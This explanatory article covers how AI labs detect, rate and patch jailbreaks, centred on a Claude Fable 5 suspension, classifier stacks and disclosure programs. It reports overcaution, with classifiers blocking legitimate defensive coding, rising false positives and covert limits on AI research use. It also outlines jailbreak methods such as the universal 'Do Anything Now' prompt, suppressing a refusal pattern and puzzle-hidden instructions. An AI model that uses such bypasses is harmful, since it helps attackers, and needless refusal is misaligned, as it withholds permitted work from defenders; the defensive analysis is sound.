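# How AI labs fix safety failures after public jailbreaks

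## What can a lab change after a model is released?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build these models, usually called labs, train them to decline some requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add further protections around them. Users and researchers have been getting past those protections since ChatGPT's first months. When a lab learns of a jailbreak in a model already in public use, it can respond with a patch, which is any change it makes after release to stop a known safety failure. Patches range from rewriting a sentence in the model's instructions to suspending the entire model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June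 2026.

In the simplest case, an attacker wraps a forbidden request in extra text. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days. Users could attach it to almost any question, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content, and get an answer. It was a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few specific behaviors.

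Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse throughout an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and protections, explains why this matters. Using a model for a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Finding a new trick for each one takes the attacker more effort, and the model's work gets worse along the way.

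### Why no model is fully resistant

In refusal training, a lab shows a model harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones, and the model learns a boundary between the two. According to CNAS, the basic weakness of this method is that the boundary is an approximation from limited data. Better data makes the boundary more accurate, but some harmful requests will always fall on the permitted side, and a jailbreak is a method for finding them.

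The model's internal workings offer little extra protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training rewards refusals without constraining how the model produces them internally. Refusal often depends on a single pattern in the model's internal activity, so a prompt that suppresses that pattern can bypass refusal entirely. The paper proposes training models to refuse through several independent patterns, so that an attack would have to suppress them all at once.

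A lab can add a separate filter, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that runs much faster than the model can't be guaranteed to catch everything the model misses. Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption and on models that Ball and colleagues concede are contrived, so it is little evidence of how hard today's filters are to beat.

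Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises full resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type and aims to make them slow and costly to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours, though OpenAI had given the institute's testers inside information that real attackers lack. There was some sign of progress two months later, when four private firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own searches still turned up new ones.

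### One request, layer by layer

Labs use several protections, together called the safeguard stack, because any one of them can fail. Suppose a user asks a model to find a weakness in some software and write code that exploits it.

First, a lab can change how strict the model is for a given account. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers a more permissive configuration and gives accounts it rates as higher risk a stricter one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained a second, more cautious refusal boundary into the model. When this boundary is switched on, the model refuses most dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve either attack or defense.

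A lab can also change its instructions in the system message, which sets out policies for the model and takes priority over what the user writes.

The request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller system that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to check only whether the topic is biological, chemical or cyber risk, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that checks it against the company's policy. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar two-stage design, in which a probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and adds about 1% to the computing required.

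If a request gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse it. The model's refusals and the classifiers work independently. After one researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the classifiers keep running even when someone persuades the model not to refuse. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, comes without the safety classifiers and is available only to selected partners. Much of the difference between the public and restricted products is therefore outside the model.

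The checks continue while the model writes. On GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a second check either blocks it or lets it continue. For Fable 5, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges nothing when a classifier stops a request before the model starts answering, but charges for the partial answer when the block comes midway. After a block, Anthropic's own products send the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

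Later, automated systems look across conversations for patterns that aren't visible in any single message. The lab can send suspicious accounts to human reviewers, who may restrict or ban them.

### What a patch consists of

Labs publish few turnaround times, so the times below are rough estimates, based on release dates where those exist and otherwise on the kind of work involved.

| Patch | What the lab does | Rough time | Main side effect |
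|---|---|---|---|
| Edit instructions | Rewrites policy text in the system message | Hours to days | Excess caution, or uneven compliance with the new text |
| Move a classifier threshold | Changes how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it | Hours to days | More harmless requests blocked |
| Retrain a classifier | Adds examples of the new attack and trains again | Days to weeks | More harmless requests blocked, often near the attack's subject |
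| Release a new snapshot | Trains and tests a new version of the model | Weeks to months | Changes in unrelated behavior |
| Restrict accounts | Limits, suspends or bans users | Minutes to days | Legitimate users lose access |
| Withdraw the model | Switches off access | Almost at once | Everyone loses the model |

The quickest kind of patch is a change to the system message, and GPT-5.6 has a good example. When the model operates a computer for someone, it must ask for confirmation before certain risky actions. OpenAI trained the model to follow a confirmation policy written in the system message, and lists as a benefit the ability to "rapidly update the system-level policy if issues are identified." This example concerns confirmations, not jailbreaks, but the mechanism is the same. Once a model has been trained to follow such a policy, staff can change the policy without retraining the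 model. The patch fails if the model disregards its instructions, which many jailbreaks get it to do. Cautious instructions can also interfere with ordinary work. OpenAI had used extra prompting to stop earlier models from overwriting users' files, but it trained this behavior into GPT-5.6 so that the model could act more independently without the warnings.

Changing a classifier's threshold is almost as simple. The classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful and blocks any that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a lab blocks on purpose. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. With a margin in place, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks.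 But lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier already scores the attack higher than ordinary traffic. Otherwise, the lab would have to block ordinary traffic too.

The remaining option is retraining. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in the 18 days between the model's suspension and the announcement of its return. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags or blocks more harmless requests (false positives) during routine coding and debugging.

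Changing the model itself takes the longest. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual pace of major updates at one or two a year, which leaves known flaws in place for months. The largest labs now move faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, updated it in August and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A new model can be much better at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier versions. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity also have to be trained separately for each new model, because the patterns differ.

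Arif and colleagues propose training a short prefix, equivalent to 50 tokens (word fragments), that the system places before every input. The model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that determine its answers, stay unchanged. The researchers first train the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it prefer those answers over its original ones. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters. On several small open models, it cut toxic output and gender bias nearly to the levels of the safer models, while a plain written instruction to be safe did little. However, these tests covered ordinary unsafe behavior, and determined attackers are harder to defend against.

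Account measures limit who can exploit a flaw but don't fix it. OpenAI calls them "a coarse tool", since attackers and defenders can ask the same questions. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Withdrawal is for cases where no narrower measure would work in time. Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity allows reviewers to raise the rating when an attack exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

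### Snapshots and aliases

The model name a user types partly determines which of these changes they can avoid. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model's weights. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the user changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots for the alias "chat-latest" on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. A program that used this alias throughout would have run on four versions in about three months. OpenAI recommends a specific model for commercial use.

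Model names can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same format but is a snapshot whose weights never change.

Even a true snapshot keeps only the weights fixed. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word can all change, and that users may notice small differences as a result. The differences can also be large. The name "claude-fable-5" refers to one set of weights, but a debugging request that Fable 5 answered in early June could trigger the new classifier in July and be answered by Opus 4.8 instead. Instructions in the system message are also separate from the weights. A lab can also change the model while keeping its safeguards the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes a revised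 model with the same safeguards as before.

### How this differs from a software patch

The word "patch" comes from software, where a vulnerability is usually in a specific place in the code, such as a missing check on input length. An engineer adds the check, colleagues review the changed lines, and the fault is gone from every copy that receives the update. Labs have one advantage over software companies, which is that they run their models on their own servers, so a patch reaches every user at once. They lose this advantage with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unpatched.

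In other respects the comparison favors software, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. A lab can't edit a line in a model's weights to make it refuse a request. It can only train the model on more examples until the learned boundary moves, which also changes how the model responds to other requests near that boundary. OpenAI's tests on biology questions show the kind of shift involved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 90.0% to 96.1%, while the share of harmless requests that the model handled without refusing what OpenAI's policy allows fell from 84.8% to 69.6%. These were new models, so no single patch explains the change. The trade-off also isn't fixed, since GPT-5.5 kept nearly all of the safety gain and answered 91.7% of the harmless requests.

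Changing which requests a model refuses can also make an old jailbreak work again, and nobody can check for that by reading the model's weights. Labs instead use regression testing, a practice borrowed from software, in which they rerun previously fixed attacks on the new version to see whether the attacks still fail. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions among the old jailbreaks it tried.

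## How did one reported jailbreak take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Claude Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. A jailbreak reported by researchers at Amazon had prompted the ban. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1, 2026, with a retrained classifier. Journalists and the companies involved have described the episode in detail, but Amazon's report isn't public.

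### A cautious launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. The two share one underlying model, so mainly safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing hacking abilities that Anthropic rates above those of all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards.

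The classifiers were strict from the start. When they linked a request to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it went to the less capable Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate security work would be rerouted too (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes how security workers were soon joking online that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. Anthropic had also limited the model's use for AI research without telling users, a policy it walked back within a day, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability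 limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The tests before launch had gone well, with one exception. Outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty program, which pays people for finding flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak. One external partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short testing window. CNAS, drawing on the model's documentation, says the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multistep tasks within days.

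Anthropic therefore launched the model expecting that someone would get past some of its safeguards, and said so. Officials later held this against the company. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A June 2 executive order had called for voluntary government oversight of new models, but the clearinghouse that might have signed off on Fable 5 didn't exist yet. Anthropic went ahead without it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

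Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material. Outsiders couldn't easily check these claims. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers had trouble telling whether Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering them.

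### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies with access to the restricted Mythos line. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 when they found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

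At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). CNAS says officials heard that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that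 Amodei refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had never refused to resolve the issue.

CNAS says more neutrally that Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model," which is true on either account. But if the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic could reliably have met it only by withdrawing the model.

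Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed government approval to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m., and its next attempt failed a minute later, according to the log in his *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

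It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers never designed for systems people use over the internet.

### How serious was it?

The administration based its case on who had found the jailbreak and what capabilities the safeguards were blocking. Sacks described the source as a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his claim that the partner had broken the guardrails separating a consumer product from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Other labs' models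 had jailbreaks too, but an administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak "narrow" and "non-universal". The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

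By June 30, Anthropic had gone through the report with Amazon and the government and had given a more specific account. The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Those that found the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

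These are a company's tests of its own product, but one outside expert who has read the report largely agrees. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, got a copy from Anthropic. She says the company isn't paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She denies that this was a bypass at all, and in her view the model helped find bugs, fix them and confirm that the fixes worked, as defenders need it to do every day.

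More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it." According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories hadn't read the report. Because many of them work with rival models daily, their letter is useful evidence of what those models can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what Amazon found.

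Moussouris and Anthropic disagree on one point, which is whether the technique was a bypass. Anthropic says it was, because it got Fable 5 to do something the classifiers were set to block. The task was still ordinary defensive work, some of which Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block.

If the flaws in Amazon's tests were simple enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, the tests couldn't show whether the same technique would also have unlocked attacks that only a Mythos-class model can carry out. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but that doesn't show that it couldn't have. Officials feared that it could, but they published no evidence. Nobody else can test this without the report.

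It is also unclear from the government's response how dangerous officials thought this jailbreak was, because they had other worries about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched. Officials were already upset that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, which Sacks said had nothing to do with the order.

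### Minor, narrow or universal

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it published a diagram to explain why it considered the jailbreak minor. The diagram divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, with a line marking where the classifiers start to block. The safety margin is just past that line, followed by the ambiguous requests and then the harmful ones.

The diagram then shows how far different jailbreaks get:

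- A minor jailbreak crosses the line but ends up in the safety margin, or sometimes among the ambiguous requests.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets all the way to a specific harmful behavior. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, since an attacker can do only one thing with them.
- A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behavior.

Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor. On June 12, it had called Amazon's technique narrow. The labels are compatible because "narrow" describes how many behaviors a jailbreak unlocks and "minor" describes how harmful those behaviors are.

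The vulnerabilities fit the minor label well. In a follow-up post, Anthropic puts finding flaws that other tools can already find in a low-risk category, which it says largely overlaps with the safety margin. The exploit code is harder to classify. In the same post, Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A strict reader could therefore call this one result a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic rates it lower because weaker models can write the same code. The company made that comparison with existing tools part of the severity scale it began drafting after the incident.

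### The patch and the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and were due to meet Commerce Department staff the next day. By Tuesday, the talks had stalled. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no lab knows how to build.

A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. But the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged the changes inadequate. Anthropic made more changes, and agency heads gradually signed off. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the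 public got Fable 5 back the next day.

The length of the suspension is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to retrain a classifier. If the official's account is right, Anthropic had a first version of the fix well before the suspension ended, and government testing, further changes and approvals took up some of the remaining time.

The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique in Amazon's report, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would block other techniques. When an attempt gets through, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company hasn't said how many attempts the figure is based on or how much their wording varied.

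Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first round of changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this gap closed. Both accounts of CAISI's opinion are secondhand, one from the company and the other from an unnamed official.

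The patch may have done little to keep this particular information from attackers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so a user who triggers the classifier may get much the same help from the older model. The patch would matter more if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it could.

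It is clearer that legitimate users face more false positives, though Anthropic has given no numbers. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong if a fix means blocking the reported technique, but right that defenders would be worse off. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5.

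Outside pressure seems to have determined both what Anthropic fixed and how quickly. The company considered the behavior low-risk, and its safeguards weren't meant to stop all low-risk defensive work. Without that pressure, it might well have accepted this gap and worked on more dangerous ones. But it needed a patch that would satisfy the government before it could sell its best model again, and it accepted more false positives to get one.

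Other labs were affected too. In early July, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it had daily technical discussions about the release, according to Axios. An anonymous lawyer told Bloomberg Government they worried that labs would stop volunteering for government tests if an inaccurate result could force them to withdraw a product. Anthropic has so far offered the government more cooperation, promising earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently, and it is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

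## Who receives jailbreak reports, and how are they ranked?

Amazon could report the Fable 5 jailbreak it found directly to its contacts at Anthropic. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts, and their options depend on which company made the model and what the jailbreak gets it to do. In the summer of 2026, anyone who got Fable 5 to help with hacking could report it through an open program, but a person who got SpaceXAI's Grok to explain how to build a chemical weapon could report it only by email.

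### How labs find out

Many jailbreakers simply post their findings on X, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for labs before release. Labs do act on public posts. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks before testing them because companies patch the exact versions that circulate widely. But attackers can read the same posts and use the prompt until the lab patches it, or reword it afterward.

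Labs also search for jailbreaks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Labs can also find unreported jailbreaks by monitoring conversations across users.

Other reports come from people and organizations the labs have invited to attack their models, including government institutes, hired red-teamers and members of private bug bounty programs. Independent groups may also send their results. FAR.AI, for example, gave the labs an unredacted version of its study before publishing, and sent the affected companies full transcripts of the successful attacks.

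Finally, labs can warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### What each company offers

The table gives the terms in August 2026, mainly as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them.

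| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, open to accepted applicants | For qualifying reports | Agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic (weapons) | Similar bounty program, also for accepted applicants | For qualifying reports | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
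| Anthropic (cyber) | Program for Fable 5 on the bug bounty site HackerOne, open to anyone | None | No agreement to sign, but researchers coordinate the timing of publication |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | None | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | None | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | No jailbreak program | None | None |

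The bounty programs for weapons jailbreaks work best as scheduled tests. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, invited researchers to attack undeployed classifiers. This may catch a flaw early, but it doesn't help someone who happens to find a jailbreak in a released model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticize programs that run for only a month or two and target one product or type of attack.

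Anthropic also has a broader bug bounty, but it covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic put jailbreaks out of scope and asked people to report them by email, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

The open cyber program came after the Fable 5 shutdown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats hacking jailbreaks so differently from weapons jailbreaks, since the weapons risk is no smaller. More secrecy about weapons is reasonable, because defenders can repair a software flaw after it leaks but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon. That would justify limiting what researchers publish, but it doesn't explain why a lab would restrict who can send it a report.

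Google says it doesn't run a disclosure program for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both can be right about different jailbreaks, since Amazon's technique took only weeks to patch and others may have no quick fix. But even a slow fix has to start with a report, and Google's channels are badly suited to receiving one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave got no acknowledgment when they tried the feedback button, and Google warns on its legal form that it may take no action. Both channels take reports about a particular answer and leave no room to explain the method that produced it.

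In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's email address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The companies with the weakest routes for reporting jailbreaks seem to be the ones that most need good ones. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques on four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemistry or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting programs probably aren't the main cause of this gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI had also spent more than a year building layered defenses.

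### What researchers object to

In Gleave's experience, good contacts get a researcher a hearing but no guarantee that a lab will act on the report. He says labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, and they alone decide when to update their safeguards. Researchers without contacts may not even reach the right team.

The confidentiality agreements are another grievance. They are meant to keep criminals from learning about a working jailbreak before the lab has patched it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this purpose but object that the agreements continue after the fix, when secrecy mostly protects the lab's reputation. The terms also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, so the jailbreaks that work on the most models may be the hardest to report widely. Some skilled people stay away as a result. When OpenAI announced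 a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to keep quiet and would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected labs. Anthropic's cyber program already lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies.

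Jailbreak research has weaker legal protection than ordinary security research. Trying to get harmful answers from a model violates the labs' usage policies. Many software companies offer "safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. Anthropic's bug bounty policy includes one, but it applies only to people who act in good faith in the company's "sole determination." Since the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, a researcher who reports one by email can't be sure the promise applies. A lab needs some discretion because an attacker and a researcher may send identical prompts, but it could still state that the promise covers jailbreak reports.

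Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits makes some companies reluctant to take reports at all. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but an ignored email is weak evidence for it, since an understaffed safety team would also leave emails unanswered.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

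When a report gets through, someone has to decide how urgent it is. Software companies have a common scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent when Anthropic and the US government disagreed over Fable 5. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks related to hacking.

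A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
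- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. One that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, scores 0.

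Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might help expert hackers but take great skill with language models to use, or it might be easy for anyone to use but help only beginner hackers.

The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples: a public prompt that switches off safety behavior across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

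The tutorial example depends on a special rule that stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if a jailbreak's capability gain is zero. Without this rule, a well-known, easy trick for getting textbook material could score high on discoverability and ease of weaponization and rank above a real threat.

The total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one. Reviewers have this discretion because adding up scores can underrate a narrow, secret technique with one terrible use.

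The floor limits a lab's ability to argue for a lower rating, but only after scoring. A lab that wanted a lower level could still argue for a lower score on one of the axes. Capability gain is the most important axis here, because a score of zero on it ends the process.

A jailbreak scores higher on the discoverability axis if a researcher posts it on X than if they report it privately. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but if labs fix the highest-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher who follows the rules and reports privately may wait longer for a fix.

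### When the same answer becomes less severe

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because attackers would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, since every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is therefore zero.

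Anthropic made the same comparison when it called the Amazon jailbreak minor. The scale has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument, because a reviewer who scores only the reported results may miss what the technique could unlock on harder tasks.

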